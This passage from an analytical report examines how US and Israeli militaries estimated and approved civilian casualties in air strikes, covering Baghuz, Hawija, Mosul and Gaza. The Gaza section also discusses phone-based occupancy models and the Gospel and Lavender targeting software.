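Austin, by then Secretary of Defense, ordered a new review after the Times published its story. General Michael Garrett and a team of 20 examined 124 documents and 29 hours of video. The summary of his findings, the U.S. Army's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), reports no violation of the rules of engagement or the law of war. The officer who ordered the strikes had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were there. Garrett accepted that some of the officer's information was wrong, but judged him on what he knew at the time, as the law requires.

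Garrett did find many failures to follow policy. Officers submitted both the first review of the casualty report and the formal investigation late, and nobody completed the steps needed to include the deaths in the Pentagon's reports to Congress. The case was still open three years later, but he found no evidence that anyone had meant to hide it. VOA's *Review Finds US Troops Didn't Violate Law in Syria Airstrike* (2022) reported that nobody was disciplined.

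His legal finding may well be correct, but it does not show whether the approval system worked. Under the rules, an officer could strike in defence of a partner without anyone above him checking or approving the request.

Garrett's count of 52 fighters, one of them a child, is harder to accept. Officials told the Times that the Pentagon's assessment had classed every adult man at the site as a fighter, whether or not he was armed. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group, objected that the law requires people to be presumed civilians when there is doubt. If CIVIC is right about the method, using it before a strike would also lower the estimate of civilian casualties.

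### Looking for the dead

After a strike, commanders depended on their staff to find out whether civilians had died. The Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019) describes Central Command's procedure. Staff sent up an initial report of any claim that American forces had harmed civilians, then assessed whether it was "more likely than not" that civilians had died or been injured. A commander could also order a full investigation.

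The coalition's decision to accept a claim of civilian casualties often depended on whether there was video. In January 2017 the task force running the campaign, officially named Operation Inherent Resolve, accepted a claim as credible because the unit that had carried out the strike reviewed its own footage and reported possible civilian casualties, according to the task force's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report* (2017). The Red Cross reported on another strike, in March, for which no surveillance video was available. In the *Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR) ICRC Report, Strike on 18 March 2017* (2017), the assessor wrote that there was "no indication" of civilian casualties, rated the claim "not credible" and recommended reassessing it if new information appeared. The lack of video did not show that nobody had died, and the coalition's public totals did not separate claims that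 staff had disproved from claims they could not check.

The coalition did the same with Baghuz, publicly rejecting Airwars' report of the deaths in May 2019 because it contained too little information about the time and place. By Garrett's account, the military already had its own case on file, because an allegation had gone up the chain of command immediately after the strikes.

McNerney and colleagues, outside researchers hired by the Pentagon, found that the military's standard for accepting a casualty report was higher than it advertised, and that officials did not do enough to seek outside information before rejecting one. Commanders treated each investigation as a separate event. The people involved in a strike often never saw the results, so they could not learn from them. The 2018 study group had also found some standards for outside reports too restrictive, and had proposed a "disputed"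 category between confirmed and not credible.

By November 2015 Woods and his colleagues judged that the coalition had probably caused 111 incidents, with between 680 and 975 reported civilian deaths. In the spring of 2016 the military still acknowledged only 26 civilians killed or wounded, after dropping more than 40,000 bombs and destroying nearly 6,000 buildings. A senior defence official told Military Times that the real toll was virtually certain to be higher, but that even ten times as many would be exceptionally low. That may be a fair view of the campaign as a whole, but no one can set a sensible cutoff value when the casualty counts used to judge it are that far off.

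In 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general recommended that the task force review every casualty report it had closed after December 2019, and the task force agreed (DoD Inspector General, 2021). Before Garrett finished his review of Baghuz, Austin ordered an action plan on civilian harm, including a new centre for the subject (Human Rights Watch, 2022). After the review, Austin told commanders to meet their deadlines.

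### The Pentagon drops the cutoff

The Joint Chiefs of Staff removed the non-combatant casualty cutoff value from American doctrine in version C of their instruction on collateral damage, dated 9 April 2018. A Pentagon spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that the department had not found the values "either effective or useful". Rules of engagement can still tie approval to a number of expected civilian casualties.

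Gersten's account of the number's origin explains some of the hostility to it. On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house. A Central Command lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. Gersten, who was running the drone operations cell, was sure they were. A few months later Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that a general whose limit was six could fire with four bystanders on the screen without further argument from the lawyers. That effort produced the limit of thirty for Iraq in 2003.

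By Gersten's account, commanders wanted the number as permission to strike from the start. He came to think it was a mistake, because it turned a judgement that commanders train for all their lives into arithmetic and encouraged everyone watching the video to join in. Deptula objected that a low value rules out attacks that the law allows. Marc Garlasco, who had worked under the limit of thirty, said that nobody had compared the predictions with actual deaths, so the number "served little purpose". He added that the models he used in 2003 relied on old census figures.

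Sarah Holewinski, a former adviser on human rights to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the cutoff as a "forcing mechanism". Without it, she argued, nobody has to discuss before a campaign how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars thought a cutoff matters most in an air war, where those who order strikes never meet the people below. He said there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs lead to fewer civilian deaths. That effect is plausible, but commanders also tend to set higher cutoffs for the hardest urban battles, where more civilians would die under any rule.

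Both sides were partly describing the same experience. The soldier who felt free to shoot when the estimate was under ten had treated the cutoff as permission, and Gersten's night-time phone calls to Austin were at least a short version of the conversation Holewinski wanted. Garlasco's objection is the most serious of the three, but it applies to the casualty estimate itself, which the Pentagon kept. Removing the threshold did not make the estimate more accurate. Woods said he would be more relaxed about losing the cutoff if the military had a working system for learning how many civilians its strikes killed. Howard told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to measure how well a particular estimating tool reduced casualties. Lewis, who had long asked for such figures, replied that it was practical.

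Garlasco believed that civilian harm mitigation, a cycle of training, planning, tracking and investigation, had replaced the number and was better. Holewinski expected the Pentagon's new policy to deal mostly with investigating deaths and making amends to families, which comes too late to protect anyone. The Pentagon had authority to spend 3 million dollars a year on payments to victims, but it paid nothing in the year before Defense Daily's report.

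## Hawija and Mosul: explosions that the estimate left out

At Hawija in June 2015 and in Mosul in March 2017, coalition bombs hit the intended building, which Islamic State was using. At least 175 civilians died in the two strikes. In both cases, coalition investigators blamed most of the destruction on explosives inside the building that the bombs set off. The American method leaves such secondary explosions out of the casualty estimate.

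### The bomb factory

In 2015 Islamic State held Hawija, a city in northern Iraq, and was building car bombs in two warehouses in the city's industrial zone. The strike on the warehouses was planned in advance, though approval was quick. According to US Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015), a working group approved the target for further development on 28 May. The next day a board validated it at 3 p.m., and at 6 p.m. the commander of the campaign approved it and asked for an expedited strike. Dutch F-16s bombed the warehouses four nights later. The Intercept (2022) identified the commander as Lieutenant General James Terry, using military files that the New York Times had obtained.

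Staff predicted that the bombs would kill no civilians and affect one civilian structure, a shed. Central Command's chief of targets later wrote that his analysts had spent hours "working and reworking this target just to make the CDE [collateral damage estimate] 'executable'". An MP in the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, said this gave her the impression of a "paper reality", in which staff had kept calculating until the result was zero.

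The quoted emails don't show what the analysts changed. They may have chosen smaller bombs or better aimpoints, as planners did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which would have been legitimate. But those techniques reduce only the effects of the bomb itself. A delayed fuze even detonates the bomb inside the warehouse, where the enemy stores explosives.

Damage assessments from the days after the strike gave these counts of buildings:

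| Damage | Around the target | Residential area about 500 feet north |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 111 | 25 |
| Severe | 75 | 52 |
| Moderate | 86 | 68 |
| Light | 160 | 103 |

The total is 680 buildings, while the estimate had predicted one shed. The Dutch commission of inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), chaired by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager, estimates that at least 70 civilians died. *Committee Sorgdrager*, by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that did its own research in the city, gives a figure of at least 85. Researchers from PAX, Utrecht University and an Iraqi organisation also reported damage to 6,000 homes and 1,200 businesses, far more than analysts had counted from the air.

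The chief of targets insisted that the estimate had been "a perfectly accurate CDE call". He may have been right in a narrow sense, because the bombs alone might well have damaged only the shed.

### How a missing explosion becomes a zero

The Level 5 worksheet has lines only for civilian buildings inside the weapon's radius, so it omits a house 500 feet away, well outside that radius. The omitted house adds nothing to the total, just as an empty house would, so a commander who sees a total of zero can't tell whether staff expect no deaths or have left out the main danger. The Joint Chiefs' advice to stay aware of the risk does not change the total, which sets the approval level.

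The cutoff for most targets was still zero in June 2015, so with an estimate of zero Terry could approve the strike on his own authority. With an estimate of one, the request should have gone to General Austin at Central Command.

Invented figures show how much the omission can matter. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a car bomb factory holds enough explosive to wreck the streets around it, and that such a blast would kill 70 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 70 = 7. If the chance is only one in fifty, the expected number is 1.4, which analysts would round up to 2. Because they would round up, a limit of zero would send every bomb factory near homes to the higher commander if there were any chance of such a blast. That would slow the campaign against car bombs, which were killing many Iraqi civilians. Austin might also have approved Hawija, since by Gersten's account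 he routinely left such decisions to the task force. But he would have decided using an estimate that reflected the risk of a bomb factory exploding beside a residential area.

The army's investigator may have proposed a higher approval level for strikes on bomb factories, regardless of the casualty estimate. Censors blacked out most of his recommendations before the report's release, but a footnote to the missing passage cites the Pentagon's review process for sensitive targets.

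### Whether anyone could have known

Defenders of the estimate reply that no method can account for an unknown quantity of explosives. "Secondary effects are impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy," the chief of targets wrote. The investigator agreed and added that thirteen other recent strikes on bomb factories had caused no collateral damage, so staff had no precedent for a blast on this scale. He found the strike lawful and concluded that nobody had expected it to harm civilians.

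The Dutch commission on the Hawija strike mainly concluded that the intelligence services had missed the large amount of explosives in the warehouses. A Dutch foreign ministry email found by Airwars gives the amount as "probably more than 18,060 kilos", but it dates from June 2015 and may well have been written after the strike. When the US Navy set off about that amount beside an aircraft carrier in 2021, the blast registered as a magnitude 3.9 earthquake.

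Everyone involved knew the buildings held explosives, because that was the reason for bombing them. The target file described a factory and weapons cache. The CIA had agreed with the choice of target but warned of possible collateral damage because a residential neighbourhood was next to it. The commission found that both the Americans and the Dutch should also have known that people lived in the industrial zone itself, and that displaced families had added to their number. The Dutch moved the strike from nine in the evening to midnight, when fewer people would be at work. The commission called this careful, but a later hour does little to protect people who sleep in the area.

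Planners could have worked from a guess at the weight of explosive. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of that weight, so a large error in the weight produces a much smaller error in the distance. A planner who assumed an eighth of the true weight would have drawn a circle about half as wide as the correct one. The air operations centre later found that the explosion at Hawija reached 400 feet from the target and that a visible shock wave went beyond 750 feet. A circle half as wide would still have taken in other buildings in the zone. Sarah Holewinski (by then Sarah Yager, at Human Rights Watch) made a similar point to The Intercept, saying planners can establish that explosives are present and roughly how large an explosion might be.

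The thirteen strikes that passed without disaster are weak evidence too. If one bomb factory in ten held enough explosives to flatten its surroundings, thirteen strikes in a row would still avoid disaster about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). Some of the thirteen also came after Hawija, so Terry could not have relied on them. The investigator himself wrote that planners should assume some secondary explosion at such sites, which leaves its size uncertain but rules out an estimate of zero.

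The Dutch commission judged that the responsible American commander knowingly took a risk, because he knew that his intelligence was limited and that homes were close by, but gave more weight to stopping the car bombs. This is hard to reconcile with the American finding that nobody expected harm. The risk may still have been lawful, since car bombs killed many people at a time, although Terry's own staff thought that losing the factory would only "moderately degrade" production in the area. Judging proportionality would have required some idea of how many neighbours might die, and the only figure on file was zero.

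### What the Dutch took on trust

The Netherlands could have refused the strike through its "red card holder", an officer at the air operations centre in Qatar who could veto any Dutch strike that broke the law of war or the Dutch rules of engagement. Jeanine Hennis, then defence minister, told MPs that a pilot could have aborted the attack, but the commission found this untrue, according to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

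The veto was of little use without information. The United States shared its intelligence fully only with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In October 2014, a Dutch soldier in Qatar who was dealing with the approval of an earlier strike noted that he had to assume the collateral damage calculations were right because he was not allowed to see them. The red card holder had a liaison officer but no lawyer or intelligence officer, although the Americans had asked their partners to bring both.

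The director of Dutch military intelligence warned the chief of defence in a memo of 31 October 2014 that the Dutch officers weighing American information could not see the data behind it. He set out five options, from changing nothing to sending enough specialists to help choose and check targets. Strengthening the Dutch position would have taken dozens of extra staff, a few million euros and nine months to a year. The extra staff would have exceeded the troop ceiling the government had already given parliament. Dutch intelligence officers became active at the centre in Qatar only in mid-2016, a year after Hawija.

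Even so, Woods reports that, according to the ministry's internal investigation, the red card holder knew the damage could exceed the American estimate. DutchNews.nl (2020) reports that the ministry's documents describe the expected further effect as "not excessive given the expected military advantage". If he reached that view before the strike, he made the judgement that the law requires and the worksheet leaves out. But the ministry finished its investigation more than a year after the strike, so the wording may partly reflect hindsight. He also could not say how much further harm he was accepting, because he had neither the calculation nor an analyst of his own.

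Two allies approved the strike at Hawija, but the second based its approval on the first's intelligence and calculations, so any mistake in them passed through both approvals.

The Dutch public learned only in 2019 that Dutch aircraft had bombed Hawija. The defence ministry told the commission that it had overwritten video from a flight over the city on the morning after the attack because it considered the footage not worth keeping. In March 2025, two months after the commission reported, the ministry found the video at an air base. It showed the industrial zone gone and part of the neighbouring residential district destroyed. The Dutch government had apologised that same month and promised reforms, as Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* records.

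### Two snipers in al-Jadida

On the morning of 17 March 2017, two Islamic State snipers were firing on Iraqi soldiers from the second floor of a house in western Mosul's al-Jadida district, and the Iraqis asked for an air strike. The general in charge of the strike cell at Erbil, who by then could approve such strikes himself, chose one 500-pound guided bomb with a delayed fuze. The house collapsed. Isler (2017), in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*, counted 101 civilians dead inside it and four next door. He could not determine what happened to another 36 people who witnesses said were there.

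Isler, an American brigadier general, published no casualty estimate, so the only prediction on record is about damage to the building. The general who approved the strike expected the effects to stay on the second floor. Engineers later calculated that the bomb should have damaged only the front of that floor, at most 16 to 20% of the house.

Isler's explanation is that Islamic State had stored more than four times the bomb's 192 pounds of explosives at the back of the second floor. Local accounts differed from his and from each other. Residents said that air strikes had killed their neighbours. The Iraqi military blamed Islamic State but counted 61 dead, while Iraqi civil defence workers at the scene reported at least 137 bodies.

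The physical evidence favours Isler's account. His team found a crater at the opposite end of the house from where the bomb had entered, and traces of two explosives that this type of bomb does not contain. But he was investigating his own side, and the traces are stronger evidence that other explosives were present than of how much there was. If the residents were right that the bomb did all the damage, that would reflect worse on the estimation method, because its weapon calculations would have been wrong by a factor of about five for an ordinary house.

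According to Isler, the coalition did not know about the explosives or the people in the house. The reply that an estimate cannot include unknown explosives is much stronger for Mosul than for Hawija, because the target was a firing position, no report placed explosives in that house, and soldiers were under fire. The coalition did know that fighters were planting bombs in the district. But it used weapons 81 times that day to support the Iraqi advance, and a rule that assumed hidden explosives in every house would have stopped nearly all of those strikes or sent them to higher commanders for approval.

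Leaving the people out of the estimate is harder to excuse. Iraqi soldiers had watched the house for three days and seen no civilians. But residents later said the fighters had knocked holes through the walls to move between buildings unseen, so someone watching from outside could miss a lot of movement. The coalition had also seen Islamic State drive families from their homes in the district. Those families had to shelter somewhere, and a neighbour had invited them into his house.

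A more senior general would have had the same wrong information. The estimate would have changed if officers had assumed that an ordinary house holds its usual residents, which is close to what NATO's commander in Afghanistan had ordered in 2011. For a house with 2,400 square feet of floor and 8 people per 1,000 square feet (both figures invented), the estimate would be 19.2, rounded up to 20 people. That would still have missed more than four fifths of those inside, but it would probably have led an officer to look for another way to deal with two snipers.

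## Gaza from October 2023: higher limits, lower ranks and faster estimates

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, with Hamas gunmen still inside Israel, the Israeli military authorised mid-ranking officers to approve strikes in Gaza that could each kill up to 20 civilians. In earlier campaigns, officers could usually approve a strike only if the estimate was zero civilian deaths. Over the following weeks, the military often estimated how many people were in a house from phone activity across the surrounding district, and it relied heavily on software to find new targets. The military confirms that it changed the rules and says its strikes were lawful. Much of the rest of this account comes from serving and former officers whom journalists did not name.

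### Israeli limits before the war

In 2002 the Israeli air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehadeh, who led the military wing of Hamas. It killed Shehadeh, his wife, his 14-year-old daughter and 14 other civilians, 11 of them children. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a late 2023 investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call, reports that the public outcry affected a strike the following year. Several Hamas leaders, including the commander Mohammed Deif, were meeting in a residential building. The air force feared that another one-ton bomb would kill the civilians inside, so it used a quarter-ton bomb, and the men escaped.

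The military later kept files on most potential targets in Gaza, including homes, according to intelligence officers who spoke to the magazine anonymously. Each file gave the number of civilians a strike would probably kill. Commanders then issued a general directive such as "Collateral Damage 5", which let officers strike any target with a figure of five or lower. A former official said that in his time he could not always get approval even for a house marked five, unless a senior commander lived there.

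This works much like the American cutoff value, but it applies to a stock of files that staff have already prepared. If commanders raise the number from five to 20, every file with an estimate from six to 20 becomes available the same day, even if no one has rechecked who lives in the house.

In earlier campaigns Israel bombed high-rise buildings to put pressure on Hamas through the public, and the estimate of civilian deaths was always zero because its procedure was to empty the buildings first. Staff phoned the residents, fired warning missiles and watched on drone video as people left, which took two to three hours. One officer said that planners gave no thought to civilian deaths because they assumed the building would be empty. The estimate was valid only if the evacuation worked, so an old file recording zero could not be relied on for a strike without warning. On 25 October 2023 Israel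 bombed the 12-storey al-Taj building in Gaza City without warning, according to residents, who said the collapse buried about 120 people.

The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, told reporters that "roof knocking", a small first strike to warn residents, no longer applied "where there is an enemy". The military said it still gave warnings when circumstances allowed, including more than 25,000 live phone conversations.

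Civilians also died under the older rules. In the 51-day war of 2014, about a quarter of the civilians killed belonged to families whose homes Israel had bombed.

### The order of 7 October

The New York Times published the fullest account of the new rules in December 2024. Its reporters had read dozens of military documents and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and other people, over 25 of whom had been involved in approving strikes. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* summarises the findings for readers in Israel. (IDF stands for the Israel Defense Forces.)

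According to Ynet, officers in past operations had approved most strikes only after determining that no civilian would die. They could sometimes accept up to five civilian deaths, and rarely ten or more. The October order raised the limit to 20 and let mid-ranking officers approve such strikes. It also covered low-ranking Hamas members, whom Israel had not previously treated as high-value targets. The limit for an ordinary fighter was now two thirds of the 30 that an American general recalled for Osama bin Laden.

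A senior Israeli officer told the newspaper that the military made the change because it believed the country's existence was at stake and expected that Hezbollah might invade from Lebanon. It wanted to make thousands of strikes quickly, and could not do so if senior commanders had to approve them. This is the usual argument for delegation, and it was a strong one on 7 October. It explains why commanders let lower-ranking officers approve strikes better than it explains why they raised the limit, since mid-ranking officers with a limit of five could also have struck quickly wherever few civilians were near.

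A limit on each strike does not limit the total risk to civilians, as American attacks on Iraqi leaders had shown in 2003. An Israeli order issued at 10:50 p.m. on 8 October allowed strikes to risk a combined total of up to 500 civilians a day. Twenty-five strikes that each risked the maximum of 20 civilians would have reached that total. The military said it hit 2,687 targets in the first five days, about 540 a day, so the average estimate would have had to stay below one civilian per target to keep within the daily limit. The command dropped this limit two days after the order, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they judged lawful. Military sources told the newspaper that the limit had been a precaution to hold down the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, thought that mid-level officers might have read it as a quota.

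Strikes expected to kill far more than 20 civilians still went to senior officers, who approved some against Hamas leaders knowing that each could endanger more than 100. Dawn, relaying a Reuters summary, reports that the high command approved a few such strikes. One may have been the attack on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023. Truthout's *Israel Leveled Entire Blocks in Gaza When Unable to Locate Target*, which relays an investigation based on military sources, reports that commanders had authorised 300 civilian deaths and that the strike killed at least 126 people.

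Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, was targeted under both sets of rules. In 2014 the military phoned his neighbours and fired a warning at the roof before it bombed his house, and everyone got out, including him. On 10 October 2023 it bombed a house he was visiting without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, among them a two-month-old baby. The number of relatives killed matches the new limit, but nobody has published the estimate, so this may be a coincidence.

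From November 2023 the military used fewer bombs, to save munitions, and halved the number of civilians that officers could put at risk in strikes on low-priority targets. It told the New York Times that it had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the law" and that conditions were hardly comparable to any other war. It pointed to Hamas's tunnels and its use of civilians as shields. Israel also denies South Africa's accusation of genocide at the International Court of Justice.

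In an earlier statement to the Guardian, the IDF said that it weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage for each strike individually, rather than by category. This is compatible with a limit of 20, since an officer could still refuse to kill 15 people for one low-ranking fighter. The dispute is over how often officers refused. About a dozen sources told the New York Times that some officers became much less strict about procedure after 7 October, while other commanders worked hard to follow it.

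### Counting residents by their phones

Applying the limit of 20 required an estimate of how many civilians a strike might harm. In earlier operations, Israeli intelligence had usually tracked who was inside a particular building. After 7 October, it often used a simple statistical model based on phone activity in a wide area instead.

In October 2023 officers in Beersheba showed reporters how the military tracked the evacuation of northern Gaza. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a map on large screens, divided into 620 blocks and coloured by how many residents had left. The data came from more than a million phones, which software located using the cell towers they connected to, along with other surveillance. Officers said the map helped determine what forces could do in each place and with which weapons.

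In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like part of the underlying data in the source code of the military's public evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake. For each block, the data gave population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, the movement of civilians, the number of attacks so far and the surnames of the largest families. The researchers could not confirm the data's origin or use, but this evidence does not depend on an unnamed officer's account.

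+972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025) explains how a block's colour turns into a casualty estimate. Two intelligence sources, both unnamed, described the procedure:

1. Software compares phone activity in the area with the level before the war and estimates what share of the people has left.
2. If no more than 20% remain, the area becomes "green", meaning cleared.
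3. The software takes the number of people who lived in each house before the war and reduces it by the area's evacuation rate.
4. Officers use the result as the number of civilians a strike on that house would kill.

So the calculation is:

estimated residents = residents before the war × (1 − share of the area that has left)

If 80% of an area's residents have left, a house that held ten people gets an estimate of 10 × 0.2 = 2. With a limit of 20, a mid-ranking officer could approve the destruction of a green-area building where 100 people used to live.

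The average can be correct for an area but wrong for every house in it, because families tend to leave together. If five houses each held a family of ten and four families have fled, the model estimates two residents per house. The total of ten is correct, but four houses are empty and the fifth has ten people in it.

The houses an army bombs are also not a random sample, because it bombs a home when it thinks a wanted man is there, and he is more likely to sleep at home if his family still lives there. If he is three times as likely to do so, the occupied house among the five has a three-in-seven chance of being the one where intelligence finds him, and the expected number of residents is about 4.3 instead of 2. The threefold figure is invented, but any such tendency raises the true number above the model's, and the model cannot include it.

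Phones that go dead cause another error. The calculation compares the number of phones now with the number before, so low phone ownership alone would not distort it, but losing power or signal does. Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity, the territory's only power station had run out of fuel, and bombing had wrecked much of the phone network. Suppose an area had 1,000 phones, and half the residents stayed, with 500 phones. If only 200 of those phones still work, the software estimates that 80% of the people have gone. It then estimates that a house of 10 now holds 2 people, when the true average is 5. The people least able to leave probably also have fewer phones. Muhammad Shehada, a Gazan analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations, told the magazine that the old, the disabled, pregnant women and orphans stay behind in every district.

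As the two sources described it, the calculation starts from the number of residents before the war and only subtracts from it, so it misses families who moved in later. By late 2023 about 1.7 million people had fled their homes. On 31 October 2023 Israel bombed an eight-storey block where displaced people were sheltering in Nuseirat, in the part of Gaza to which it had told northerners to flee. Rescuers recovered between 30 and 45 bodies on the first day, and journalists thought more than 150 people had died. Airwars, the British group for which Woods had tracked the war against Islamic State, recorded allegations of civilian harm in the south every day after the evacuation order.

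Tower data also gives only a rough position, so a phone near the edge of one block can be counted in the next. An afternoon reading does not show families who come back later for food or clothes, or who return at night because the shelter is full. A drone check of the house just before the strike could catch this, but according to the two sources, officers often did no detailed check of the house, and in some cases did not confirm that the target himself was there.

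They also said that the military did not count the dead afterwards. When Israel bombed one school in 2025, it killed three times as many civilians as the military had thought were inside. Nobody can correct the evacuation rates without comparing the estimates with the actual deaths. One source said that the whole area "we were in" in Khan Younis, in southern Gaza, appeared green when it clearly was not. In May 2025 a strike in the city hit the home of a doctor, Alaa al-Najjar, killing nine of her ten children and fatally wounding her husband. The military said that it had targeted "suspects" and that the area had been evacuated. It had not answered the magazine's questions about the model when the article appeared.

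The phone map was still useful, because the American density tables would have been hopeless in Gaza after Israel told a million people to move. An officer who sees that a block is still crowded can hold off or choose a smaller bomb. The IDF said in its statement to the Guardian that it used a variety of methods and intelligence to estimate harm. Staff go wrong when they apply a district's figure to one house and treat it as a count. Under the presumption NATO's commanders adopted in Afghanistan, the ten residents of a house would stay in the estimate until someone had seen them leave.

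### Gospel and Lavender

The military ran through its list of prepared targets within days, according to the New York Times. To find new targets and keep bombing at the same pace, it turned to two systems, neither of which fires weapons. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings, and Lavender rates people.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had described the speed of this approach before the war, and under his own name. He told Ynet that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the campaign of 2021 a new centre using AI produced 100 a day. The number of targets Israel struck, as +972 Magazine compiled it from several sources, rose sharply in the next war:

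| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 7 October to 10 November 2023 | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

In 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of worthwhile targets at 100 to 200 strikes a day, according to officers who served then. In 2023 it was still finding them after nearly two months. Software cannot be the only reason, because by then Israel was trying to destroy Hamas and had loosened its rules.

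A source from the targeting centre told the magazine that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study each target, and felt that their superiors judged them on the number they produced. A former intelligence officer said that a human looked at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports both critics' doubts and the military's position that the Gospel helps to identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. The sources' and the military's accounts could both be true of the same strike. An accurate system can lower the harm from each attack and still raise the total if it makes three times as many attacks possible.

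More is known about how Lavender works, mostly because the head of AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, gave a public presentation in February 2023 on a very similar tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The tool uses a method called positive unlabeled learning. Developers give the software data on people whom the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group and on everybody else, whose status is unknown. The software looks for features that the suspects share and scores everybody else on them. Officers then choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target, so a lower threshold produces a longer list with more mistakes.

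Nobody outside the military knows which features count. The commander of Unit 8200 suggested some in a 2021 book, including membership of a chat group with a known suspect and frequent changes of phone or address. War makes ordinary people change phones and addresses too, so a family that has fled three times and borrowed a cousin's phone would look more suspicious in such data than it did in September 2023.

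+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) made the most serious claims, all from unnamed intelligence officers. They said that early in the war the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected fighters, and that commanders let staff use its lists although it was wrong in about one case in ten. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes one source who spent about "20 seconds" on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that pace, one officer could review the entire list in about 206 hours. Checking for a male voice or name would catch a woman marked by the software, but not a man it had misidentified. The sources said that officers could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter and more than 100 for some commanders. The New York Times reported similar figures eight months later, partly from documents. These limits are therefore the best supported of the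 Lavender claims, though the two investigations may have shared some sources.

If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 of the roughly 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake. The 90% accuracy must mean that nine in ten of the marked people belonged to an armed group. Gaza had roughly a million adults, of whom some 30,000 were Hamas members by Israel's estimate. Software that judged each adult correctly 90% of the time would mark 27,000 members and 97,000 other people, far more than were on the list. Membership is also a loose standard, since the law protects a Hamas clerk who does not take part in fighting.

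When the wrong man is named as a target, the officer weighs harm to his wife and children against a military advantage that does not exist. A misread drone video led to the same kind of error in Afghanistan. According to press reports, another tool, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted staff when a man marked as a target entered a particular place, often his family's home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function.

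Fortune (2024) pointed out that the magazine named none of its sources and that nobody had verified their accounts. The military denied the main points and said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom officers may attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tries to reconcile the two versions, notes that the military rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The versions conflict less than they seem to, because a database that ranks people by suspicion is not formally a list of approved targets, and an analyst who confirms a name in 20 seconds has formally reviewed it. It is still unclear how much time and independent evidence that review involved across thousands of strikes.

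*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can settle this without access to the systems. Its author, Sylvia, first thought that the Gospel played a limited part in targeting, but the reports on Lavender made him less sure. He judged that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Sylvia (2025) repeated that judgement a year later, when the military had still not given outsiders access to the systems.

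Officers chose the important settings: the threshold, the number of acceptable deaths and the time allowed for review. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch makes this point in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. An approval rule can name a person responsible for every strike and still leave that person no real choice but to approve it.

### The deaths that outsiders could count

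Airwars studied 606 incidents of civilian harm from October 2023 and verified at least 5,139 civilian deaths, including at least 1,900 children. That is an average of between eight and nine deaths per incident, well within what a mid-ranking officer could approve. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* lists 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, the figure that the New York Times used.

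Airwars could also identify a dead militant in only 26 of the 606 incidents. Those 26 strikes killed 32 militants and 522 civilians, about 16 civilians for each militant. The true share of strikes that killed a militant was surely higher, because armed groups do not announce all their losses and many bodies stayed under rubble. But the ratio in the documented cases is close to the limits that the anonymous officers described.

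The Israeli military's own figures also imply a high civilian share. In November 2023 it estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 fighters. The authorities in Gaza, which Hamas runs, then counted about 14,800 dead, so by these numbers fighters made up between 7% and 20%. (+972 Magazine reported that the totals from Gaza did not differ much from Israeli estimates, and also that some dead fighters were missing from them.)

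Two years into the war, Crawford (2025), in *Human Toll in Gaza*, put the dead and injured at 236,505, more than a tenth of the prewar population. The figure comes from Gaza's health ministry, and Crawford warned that it may significantly undercount violent deaths. It covers both fighters and civilians, and people killed on the ground as well as from the air, so it cannot be used to test the military's casualty estimates. Testing them would require comparing the predicted figure for each strike with the number of people who died in it. The Israeli military has the predictions, but according to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2025, it never collected the number of deaths from each strike.

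## Yemen and Iran, 2025–2026: approval levels lowered and checking staff cut

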